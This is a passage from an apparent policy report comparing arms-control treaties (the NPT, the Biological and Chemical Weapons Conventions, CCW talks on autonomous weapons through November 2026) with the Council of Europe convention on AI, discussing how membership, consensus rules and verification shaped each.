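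### Three failed reviews

The disarmament promise has disappointed most of the states that asked for it, and their frustration led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. These states also have little leverage left. They can no longer threaten to let the non-proliferation treaty lapse, because the parties extended it indefinitely at the 25-year conference in 1995. Their remaining leverage is the review conference, which by custom adopts its final document by consensus.

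The conference of April and May 2026 failed mainly over Iran. The United States and Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the sentence and wanted the document to condemn the attacks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text to a decision. Russia, China and Iran also blocked a proposal to save just the part on improving future reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

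Even without the Iran dispute, the document would have committed the nuclear powers to little. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five nuclear powers in the treaty worked together to remove specific commitments, although they were quarrelling about almost everything else. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed between the first and last drafts, including language on a successor to New START, on not using nuclear weapons first, and on keeping them under human control.

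*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that three reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in a row have failed for the first time. The United States blocked agreement in 2015, and Russia did so in 2022. In October 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 150 to 7 to call on the nuclear powers to carry out their disarmament duties (Jiji Press, 2026). China and Russia voted against, and the United States and France abstained.

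The treaty's obligations remain in force, and no state has yet left because of the failed reviews. But other governments have not been able to make the two powers that drafted it keep their promise to disarm. Inspectors check compliance with the ban on spreading weapons, while the treaty sets no deadline or numerical target for disarmament and assigns no one to verify it.

### A biological ban without inspectors

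The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states make and store them. In 1967 Hungary asked the General Assembly to demand strict compliance with it, and Malta proposed revising it. The United States opposed the Hungarian text, which would have implicitly condemned American use of chemicals to strip forests in Vietnam. The Soviet bloc opposed any revision, and both proposals lapsed.

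Britain broke the deadlock by suggesting in 1968 that negotiators deal with biological weapons first. Its 1969 draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons that November, partly because the military saw little use for them. In August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union again presented separate but identical drafts in Geneva. These left out the British investigation procedure and sent complaints to the Security Council, where both had a veto. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975.

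The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and storage of biological weapons, but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union, which helped draft it, greatly expanded its secret weapons programme after signing and eventually employed tens of thousands of people in it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed bad meat until 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

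From 1995 the parties negotiated a protocol on inspections. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Biology is a hard case for people who draw optimism from their theory, because a fermenter used for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and an inspector has to look closely to tell which it is doing.

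The convention shows the risk that the two strongest states, if they write the text, will quickly agree on a ban that does not require either to prove compliance.

### Chemical weapons, 1980 to 1992

The biological convention committed its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union held their own talks from 1976 to 1980. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva set up a working group in 1980 and in 1984 gave it a mandate to negotiate a text. The delegates kept a "rolling text", a draft that grew longer each year, with brackets around every disputed phrase.

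The main dispute was again over inspections. In April 1984 the American vice-president, George H. W. Bush, presented a draft that would have let inspectors into suspected government sites at short notice, with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union rejected this until August 1987, when Gorbachev's government accepted the principle. The United States then became reluctant to let foreigners into its own secret facilities, much as it had over the INF Treaty, and in 1991 it proposed a weaker version.

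Iraq made the matter more pressing by using chemical weapons against Iranian troops for much of the 1980s and killing thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas at Halabja in March 1988. No campaign as large as the later landmine movement formed, but governments could see that poor countries were acquiring the weapons. The chemical industry, whose plants a treaty would open to inspectors, helped work out rules it could accept.

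The two superpowers meanwhile negotiated over their own stockpiles, which made up over nine-tenths of the chemical weapons that states later declared. In September 1989, in Wyoming, they agreed to exchange data on their weapons and visit each other's sites. In June 1990 President Bush and Gorbachev signed an accord to stop production and cut each stockpile to 5,000 tonnes by 2002. The accord never entered into force, because the two sides could not finish the inspection rules before the wider convention superseded it. Still, the other delegations in Geneva could see from it that the largest owners meant to destroy most of their weapons.

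It did not settle whether they would destroy their entire stockpiles. The United States had wanted to keep 2 per cent of its stockpile until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined, and to keep the right to retaliate in kind. Many developing countries thought this would repeat the NPT by setting different rules for countries that had the weapons and countries that did not. In May 1991, soon after the Gulf War, Bush dropped both demands and called for a treaty within a year.

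Australian officials sounded out governments on each bracketed phrase, and in March 1992 Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, presented a complete text with a compromise for every dispute. The German chairman of the talks, Adolf von Wagner, then produced his own draft, which drew on the Australian text. The conference sent the resulting text to the General Assembly in September, and 130 countries signed the convention in Paris over three days in January 1993.

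Australia could not have done this in 1984, when the superpowers disagreed on inspections. By 1992 they agreed on the essentials, and delegations would compromise on the remaining issues only if everyone else gave something up at the same time. A government outside the main dispute was well placed to propose such a trade.

### Inspections and destruction

The Chemical Weapons Convention was to take effect 180 days after the sixty-fifth state ratified it, regardless of which states had joined. Hungary became the sixty-fifth in October 1996, before either the United States or Russia had ratified. American officials then warned the Senate that the United States would have no say in setting up the inspectorate if it stayed out. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect in April 1997. Russia joined later that year.

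The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance in three ways:

1. Members declare their weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors verify the declarations and watch the destruction.
2. Members also declare civilian plants that handle chemicals of concern. The closer a chemical is to a weapon, the stricter the limits and the more frequent the inspections.
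3. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The host may cover equipment and restrict access to some rooms, but must make a reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

The OPCW's executive council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. A suspected state therefore needs a large majority to keep inspectors out, whereas under a consensus rule a single objection would be enough. But no member state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century, probably because a fruitless search would embarrass the accuser.

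Eight members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, including about 40,000 in Russia and 28,000 in the United States. All eight were supposed to destroy them by 2007, or by 2012 with an extension. Russia finished in 2017. The United States destroyed its last chemical weapon, a rocket, at a depot in Kentucky in July 2023, so inspectors have now verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. No other multilateral treaty has eliminated such a large stockpile of weapons owned by major powers.

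The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification works very well on stocks that governments declare, but much less well on small hidden ones. Syria joined in 2013 under American and Russian pressure after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after the country joined. In 2018, months after Russia said it had destroyed its stockpile, a nerve agent from a Soviet-era programme poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

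Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Israel has signed it without ratifying. Its 193 members include every state known to have had a large chemical arsenal except North Korea.

### Depth and breadth

As the three-state example showed, a treaty that needs everyone's agreement tends to require little of its members, which creates a trade-off between depth and breadth. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that governments can reduce this trade-off by choosing the order in which states join. They say a few committed states should set strict rules first and admit others as they become willing to accept them.

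Suppose five states each have 100 weapons and are discussing a common cap. State A wants a cap of 10, B 20, C 40, D 60 and E 80. They move the cap ten weapons at a time. Each step needs a two-thirds vote, and each state votes for any step that brings the cap closer to the one it wants.

| Stage | Votes needed | Resulting cap | Why it stays there |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five start together | 4 of 5 | 60 | Only A, B and C want it lower |
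| A, B and C start alone | 2 of 3 | 20 | Only A wants it lower |
| D joins them | 3 of 4 | 20 | Only C and D want it higher |
| E joins them | 4 of 5 | 20 | Only C, D and E want it higher |

The same five states end up with a cap of 20 or 60, depending on which of them started the agreement. The founders' advantage comes from the two-thirds rule, which protects whatever cap is already in place. If a simple majority could change the cap, C, D and E would raise it to 40 as soon as all three were members, and starting with all five states at once would also produce 40.

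The example leaves out two things that matter a great deal in arms control. One is who has the weapons. If A, B and C have 20 each and D and E have 220 each, a joint start with a limit of 60 each cuts the total from 500 to 180. When A, B and C start alone, the total doesn't fall until D and E join. The campaign against landmines began roughly this way, except that its founders did have mines to give up.

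The other question is why D or E would join at 20. As outsiders, they benefit from the founders' restraint and keep their own weapons. To bring them in, the founders have to offer something outsiders cannot get. The Chemical Weapons Convention has barred members from trading some chemicals with non-members since 2000, and American chemical companies lobbied for ratification partly to avoid losing that trade. The NPT requires safeguards on nuclear exports to states without the bomb, which made staying outside the treaty less attractive to any country that wanted reactors.

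Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, objects that the trade-off between breadth and depth depends on every state having the same limit. If each state can accept a different limit, a reluctant member does not weaken the others' promises, and leaving it out only loses its contribution. His main example, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, started in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together used 82 per cent of those chemicals. By contrast, *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* finds that the world trade system affected its members' trade most when it had the fewest members, and less as others joined.

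Both arguments can be right, because trade rules apply roughly equally to all members, whereas pollution limits can vary. The arms treaties differ in the same way. The NPT has one set of obligations for the five countries that had tested a nuclear bomb by 1967 and another for the rest, which is how it gained so many members while still requiring a lot of most of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to give up all its chemical weapons, which was possible only because the two countries with the largest stockpiles had already decided to get rid of nearly all of theirs.

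Downs, Rocke and Barsoom advise founding a treaty with the states most willing to limit themselves. Neither treaty quite follows this advice, and the NPT's founders were the states most willing to limit others.

### Rules that latecomers did not write

Starting with a small group is unfair to those who join later, since they accept rules they had no part in writing. Brazil's foreign minister said in 1968 that the superpowers were trying to deny developing countries the right to a technology of their own. China, which had no seat at the Geneva talks, called the NPT anti-Chinese collusion. India has objected for more than half a century to a treaty that lets five countries keep their weapons and would require India to give up its own.

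The usual reply is that states are legally free to stay out, though they are less free in practice when staying out means losing access to reactors or chemicals. A stronger reply is that a small group can finish a text when a large one often can't. In May 1968 the American and Soviet delegates warned Latin American diplomats of the danger of reopening the talks to 124 states, and their concern was reasonable. Two-thirds rules also make the unfairness last, as the five-state example shows. Amending the NPT requires the approval of every nuclear-armed party, so the founders can indefinitely keep rules that suit them.

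The chemical weapons talks suggest a partial remedy. About forty countries took part, the superpowers gave up their claim to special treatment before the talks ended, and a middle power wrote much of the compromise. The talks took over a decade, compared with less than two years for the main NPT negotiations, but no large group of members now complains that the convention divides the world into haves and have-nots.

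Some AI proposals follow the NPT more closely. Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", under which leading states would regulate their own most capable AI, share its benefits widely, and together restrict supplies to countries that stay out. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that such clubs can deepen the division between states, as critics say the nuclear rules have done. The shared benefits would have to be worth more than the NPT's good-faith promise of disarmament has been. If Washington and its allies wrote the rules first, China would be where India was in 1968, but with far more capability.

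## Talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. NGOs have campaigned for a treaty on them since 2013, longer than for any other agreement on AI. Five states backed a ban when talks began, and about 130 now support a binding agreement of some kind. But the talks have stayed in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any party can block a decision, and in November 2026 Russia refused to let the other parties use the word "negotiate".

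### From five states to a majority

The UN first took up autonomous weapons as a human rights issue. In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, warned about machines that might target people automatically. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that the UN's debate on the dangers of AI began with that report.

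In April 2013 a group of NGOs launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Human Rights Watch coordinated it, and Jody Williams of the landmine campaign was among the founders. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, has more than 300 member organisations.

In November 2013 the CCW's parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They had set an encouraging precedent in 1995 by banning blinding lasers before armies came to rely on them. But every country developing autonomous weapons had a veto. At the first talks, in May 2014, only Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Vatican supported a ban, according to The Verge's *Only five countries actually want to ban killer robots*.

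A formal group of government experts began work in 2017, and in 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. These hold that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that governments should check whether new weapons are lawful. The principles are not binding and mostly restate existing law, so the states developing the weapons could accept them easily.

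The CCW holds a review conference every five years. By the December 2021 conference, a majority of its 125 parties wanted curbs on autonomous weapons for the first time, according to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed 40 countries that had called for new law, which suggests that some of this majority had not yet committed to a treaty. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations. The United States proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, but few other countries were interested. The conference settled on ten days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals" and elaborate "possible measures".

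Russia held up the first of those meetings with procedural objections in March 2022, two weeks into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Stars and Stripes (2022) reports that the Ukrainian delegate accused Russia of blackmail, and that the Russian delegate complained that sanctions discriminated against his country.

### A ban on some systems and limits on the rest

Stop Killer Robots first asked for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons, but navies have used something close to them for decades. In automatic mode, a ship's defensive gun can detect an incoming missile and fire before a sailor has time to react. Few governments want to outlaw such guns, so most supporters of a treaty now propose prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the others.

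Anews reports that the ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people. Others would remain legal within limits, for example on what they may attack, for how long and over what area. The ship's gun would remain legal because it fires at missiles, usually far from civilians, with a crew watching. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) describes a swarm of drones programmed to kill everyone wearing a red sweater, which the rule would prohibit. A drone that hunts tanks would be subject to the limits, so a commander might lawfully release it over an empty plain for an hour, but not over a town for a week.

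The ban on unpredictable weapons stays close to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The ban on targeting people goes further, because soldiers are normally lawful targets. The draft that experts discussed in September 2026 omitted this second ban. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to adopt the draft anyway and add the ban during negotiations.

That draft came out of a mandate the CCW's parties had agreed in 2023. The mandate gave the experts until 2026 to write "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). From 2024 the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a rolling text, as the chemical weapons negotiators had, and revised it between sessions.

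Delegates argued at length about the word "lethal". SIPRI reports that most states wanted to delete it from the description of the weapons, while China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it. Without the word, the rules would more clearly cover systems meant to destroy equipment or to injure people without killing them.

States disagreed more deeply over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which the draft used to describe what a human must contribute. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists Australia, Austria, Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom among the phrase's supporters, and Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents. Russia called the phrase subjective and said it had no basis in international law. The United States said it was a new term and not a requirement of the laws of war. The United States was right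 that existing treaties do not contain the phrase, but supporters of a new treaty want to add to the law.

In a 2024 submission to the UN, the US government argued that what matters most is whether the people using a weapon can rely on it to select and engage targets, and that technical criteria could become obsolete as the technology advances. In March 2026 American delegates again declined to accept fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. A weapon passes the American test if it reliably hits what its commander intends, however little the commander does after launch.

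The experts' last session ended in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The news agency RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down". But all 128 parties accepted it, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), so supporters of a treaty now had a common text to work from. By then 76 states had endorsed earlier versions as a basis for negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, more than half its membership.

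### The General Assembly votes

The 2023 mandate ran for three years. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* argues that this length was meant to keep the subject away from the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. If that was the aim, it failed, because the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

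| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the experts' text, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations in the CCW on an instrument |

Support for the resolutions hardly changed as their requests grew more demanding, which is an achievement for the sponsors. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the next two. The only other countries to vote against in October 2026 were Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, as Løvold reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

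The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, though campaigners cite them as proof that the world wants one. The resolution called for negotiations on an "instrument", a word that also covers voluntary guidelines, so a government could vote for it without wanting new law. Automated Decision Research, which belongs to the campaign, counts 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument, which is still about two-thirds of the world's countries.

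### The review conference of November 2026

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. As the next review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons approached, governments had three timetables to choose from.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest timetable, with 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). They left the prohibitions to the negotiators, who would build on the September text. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of that period. The United States proposed five years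 of discussions on non-binding guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026).

Russia began with a dispute over observers' speaking rights. In the week before the conference, two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, broke up without agreeing on an agenda. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia wanted to let observers speak only in one slot at the end of the day and only "in a non-politicised manner", and to stop the whole slot if any party complained. The main target was the European Union, an observer that often used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland said the conditions would give Russia "a prospective veto" over what observers said. The United States and the United Kingdom also objected.

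On Monday 16 November Russia blocked the conference's agenda for the same reason. No other state supported it, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but under the consensus rule one state's objection was enough. Delegates continued in informal meetings. On the last day the delegation from Egypt, which has never ratified the CCW, shouted at the conference president because states that are not parties had been excluded from the negotiations, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which cites The Guardian.

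A clear majority supported Schialer's timetable early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted the one-year version. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree on the outcome.

| When | What the draft mandate proposed |
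|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with every key term in dispute: "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
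| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The wording matters because a CCW protocol is a treaty, while an "instrument" can be almost any written document, and experts can "elaborate" one for years without committing their governments. The reference to prohibitions and restrictions was the last trace of the two-part rule, and it was deleted in the final ninety minutes.

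Delegates heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If that was true, proposing negotiations on something weaker would not have satisfied him. The majority gave up the protocol on Friday night to win Russia over, then gave up negotiations a few hours later.

The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed to reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. An expert group will spend two years on the text and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The parties would then have to adopt any protocol by consensus.

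### Where eight governments stood

Press reports contradict each other on whether France and Germany supported binding rules. WGCU, an American public radio station, lists both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for such rules. The Guardian's report, as retold by Antena 3, names them with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as arms developers that opposed a new binding law. The same report says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one.

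In November 2025, 44 states submitted a working paper to the CCW that called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. The United Nations (2025) lists France and Germany among them, but not the other six governments in the table below. The paper did not require the instrument to be binding, and during the conference France promoted a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Both governments probably wanted negotiations to start and were willing to accept a text that was only partly binding.

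| Government | Joined the 2025 paper | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Voluntary guidelines, with five years to write them |
| Russia | No | No negotiations and no mention of prohibitions |
| Israel | No | Opposed to binding rules |
| China | No | Open to a protocol, on terms it has not made clear |
| United Kingdom | No | For human control, but reportedly against a new binding law |
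| France | Yes | For negotiations on a partly binding text |
| Germany | Yes | For negotiations and human control; reports differ on binding law |
| Ukraine | No | Reportedly open to a protocol |

The United Kingdom held its position before the conference. In 2022 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States in proposing a set of "principles and good practices", which Reaching Critical Will lists among that year's papers. The United Kingdom therefore agrees with Germany about what humans should control, but has long preferred to set this out in a non-binding document.

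Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation acted in bad faith and that the American delegation sought consensus. Løvold blames both countries. Both accounts can be true, because Russia's obstruction gave the United States most of what it wanted and let the American delegates appear helpful. The Americans mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, but would not commit to a treaty.

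China's position is the hardest to classify. Human Rights Watch counted China in 2021 as favouring a ban on using autonomous weapons, but not on making them. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* calls China's position "strategically ambiguous". In 2018 China proposed a very narrow definition, covering only weapons that cannot be switched off once launched and can learn beyond what their makers expected. Few armies would want such weapons, so China would give up little by banning them. Because Russia objected in November, China never had to say whether it would accept a broader ban.

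### A small step or an empty one

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, and Thöni both called the outcome a "significant achievement". After more than ten years of discussion, the CCW had agreed to develop an international instrument by a deadline and had not ruled out making it binding. Nakamitsu admitted that one could also take a more negative view, and she was disappointed that the procedural disputes had left no time to review how parties were carrying out the convention's existing rules.

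Campaigners were much harsher. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and another campaigner called the deal a "nothing burger". In the Los Angeles Times's *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American NGO, said that states had agreed only to talk for a fourteenth year.

The new mandate is slightly stronger than the 2023 one because the experts must now write the instrument itself rather than elements of one. Under both mandates, any party can block the result and the legal status is open. Nakamitsu is therefore right that there has been progress, but at this pace, agreement on a binding text by 2028 looks unlikely.

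The two sides also disagree about how much harm a two-year delay will do. The ICRC, in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), says the weapons are "already a reality". Experts cited by the German news agency DPA said there was no evidence yet that anyone was using fully autonomous lethal weapons. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), from the Finnish research institute FIIA, takes a position between these, finding that human oversight is decreasing in some systems used in Ukraine. Some of the figures in this debate concern other weapons. Alabama Public Radio reports a UN finding that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, but people still control those drones remotely, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered them.

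The mandate may have harmed the campaign more than a complete failure would have. The CCW's failure to agree on a cluster munitions mandate in 2006 pushed Norway to start its own talks. In 2026, by contrast, hesitant governments can say that a process exists and that they want to see its results. Stop Killer Robots seems to have foreseen this. It said before the conference that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject", but no state rejected the mandate.

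### Whether to leave the CCW

Supporters of a treaty have three ways around the veto, the first of which is within the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. That takes 65 of the 128 parties, and 70 have already said they are ready to negotiate. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt any new protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus. Russia could therefore probably block any agreement at such a conference, though it could not easily stop the conference from meeting.

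The second way is a mandate from the General Assembly, like the one that started negotiations on the nuclear weapons ban. In October 2026 the supporters of negotiations won 97 per cent of the votes cast for or against, far above the two-thirds they would need. Talks under the Assembly would also be open to the more than sixty UN members, including Egypt, that are not parties to the CCW. Some of the 163 states that voted in favour would presumably drop out if a resolution moved the talks away from the great powers, since they voted for negotiations inside the CCW.

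The third is a separate process on the Ottawa model, which Human Rights Watch suggested in 2021. Two days before the 2026 conference opened, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare such a process in parallel. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said during the conference that governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

The usual reply is that such a treaty would bind the states that need it least. Electe's *The Treaty That Explains Everything*, a company newsletter, argued months before the conference that a treaty without the main arms producers would regulate almost nothing. The United States, Russia and Israel would certainly stay out. Ukraine could hardly join while Russia was free to use the weapons against it, and its trouble with the landmine ban would be another reason for caution. Finland is among the 44 states that backed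 negotiations in 2025, but that year it also gave notice that it was leaving the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia. It might drop its support for limits on autonomous weapons for a similar reason.

Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatize than mines were, because a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person or a program chose the target, which can depend on a software setting. An NGO network like the Landmine Monitor could report deaths from drones, but it would struggle to prove that any of those deaths resulted from a treaty violation.

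The reply is weaker here than against the nuclear ban, because autonomous weapons are spreading well beyond a few great powers. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute points out that some are easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups. That makes them harder to control, but it also means that a treaty among willing states could limit weapons its members might acquire, whereas the parties to the nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons to give up. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden all make advanced arms and joined the 2025 paper. If they accepted binding limits, their armed forces and arms companies would have to change what they buy and sell.

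Much therefore depends on whether those governments would follow the campaign out of the CCW, and their record suggests they might not. The 2025 paper called for negotiations within the convention, as did the seven states with the quickest timetable. Nakamitsu urged all the parties to start on the new mandate the following Monday. By early December no government appeared to have offered to host separate talks. In 1996, by contrast, Canada made such an offer on the day the CCW conference on landmines closed.

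## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The first binding treaty on AI began in a regional organisation, the Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and works on human rights. The United States took part in the negotiations, and the treaty opened for signature in September 2024. By early December 2026 it had two of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force, neither of them from the United States.

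The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, though its members include all 27 EU countries. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, but it also writes treaties that countries outside Europe can join, such as its 2001 convention on cybercrime.

### From committee to treaty

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, gives the fullest account of the negotiation. It draws on documents and seven anonymous interviews from July and August 2025. Two were with members of the bureau that steered the talks, and the others were with a government negotiator, a European Commission official, an NGO representative, a business representative and an AI expert. The sample is small, and some of the study's claims about motives depend on a single interview.

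In July 2019 the Council's member governments named AI a priority, and in September they set up a committee to study whether a treaty was feasible. In December 2020 the committee recommended a new binding convention rather than a voluntary text or changes to existing treaties. A negotiating committee took over in January 2022, and in June governments gave it a mandate that provided for a binding instrument. Governments have not agreed on such a mandate in thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons.

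The European Commission then slowed the talks because the EU was still drafting its own AI law, the AI Act, and the Commission did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate in November 2022, and serious bargaining began the following spring. Negotiators finished in March 2024, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May.

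### Who was in the room

Only the 46 member states could vote. Eleven other states took part as observers: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. The Commission negotiated for the EU's 27 members, which are more than half of the Council's members. China, India and Russia were absent. The Council had expelled Russia over its invasion of Ukraine.

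Hoxtell finds that the Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations, although the United States had no vote. The Biden administration wanted democracies to agree on how governments should use AI. A member of the bureau said the administration also saw the treaty as useful in its rivalry with China.

Sixty-eight representatives of NGOs, universities and companies could speak at the full sessions, but governments shut them out of the group that drafted the text. The United States, Britain and some EU countries wanted confidentiality, and the European Commission, which had at first favoured open drafting, gave way. Officials said that a closed group would work faster and speak more frankly, and that negotiating positions had been leaking. NGO representatives received some drafts but had little time to respond, and they could not ask their own members for comments because the group's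 papers were secret.

The NGOs won less than the landmine campaign, which had supplied much of its treaty's wording. Their gains included a duty to assess AI's effects on human rights and, in the official commentary, some language on environmental impact. Companies such as Meta, Microsoft and IBM also took part, but business attendance fell sharply after a working draft came out in July 2023. American firms did not expect new rules from the treaty, and European ones would have to obey the AI Act anyway.

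### What the text requires

The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets out seven principles, including privacy, non-discrimination and accountability, but creates no new human rights. Parties must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a government whose laws already meet the standard doesn't have to change them.

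Some duties are more concrete. According to the Council of Europe, parties must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, can get enough information to challenge a decision based on one, and can complain to an authority. Parties must also assess risks repeatedly, and their authorities must be able to ban or suspend particular uses. There are no international inspectors; national bodies supervise compliance, and a Conference of the Parties will review how well governments carry out the treaty.

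How much of this applies depends on who is using the AI and for what purpose.

| User | Example | What the convention requires |
|---|---|---|
| Public authority, or a company acting for it | Ranking welfare claims | All the duties |
| Police | Investigating a burglary | All the duties, unless national security is at stake |
| Other companies | Deciding who gets a loan | The party must address the risks, by a method it chooses |
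| Intelligence agency | Searching for foreign spies | The party need not apply the convention |
| Armed forces | Choosing military targets | Nothing, because defence is outside its scope |
| Developer of an unreleased system | Training a new model | Almost nothing, unless testing could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law |

The last row limits what the treaty could do about the most capable models. If building such a model is itself the danger, the convention mostly does not cover it.

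### The choice over companies

Negotiators argued most about whether the treaty should cover private companies. The Commission wanted it to cover them unless a party opted out. The United States, with support from Britain, Canada and Japan, wanted it to cover them only if a party opted in.

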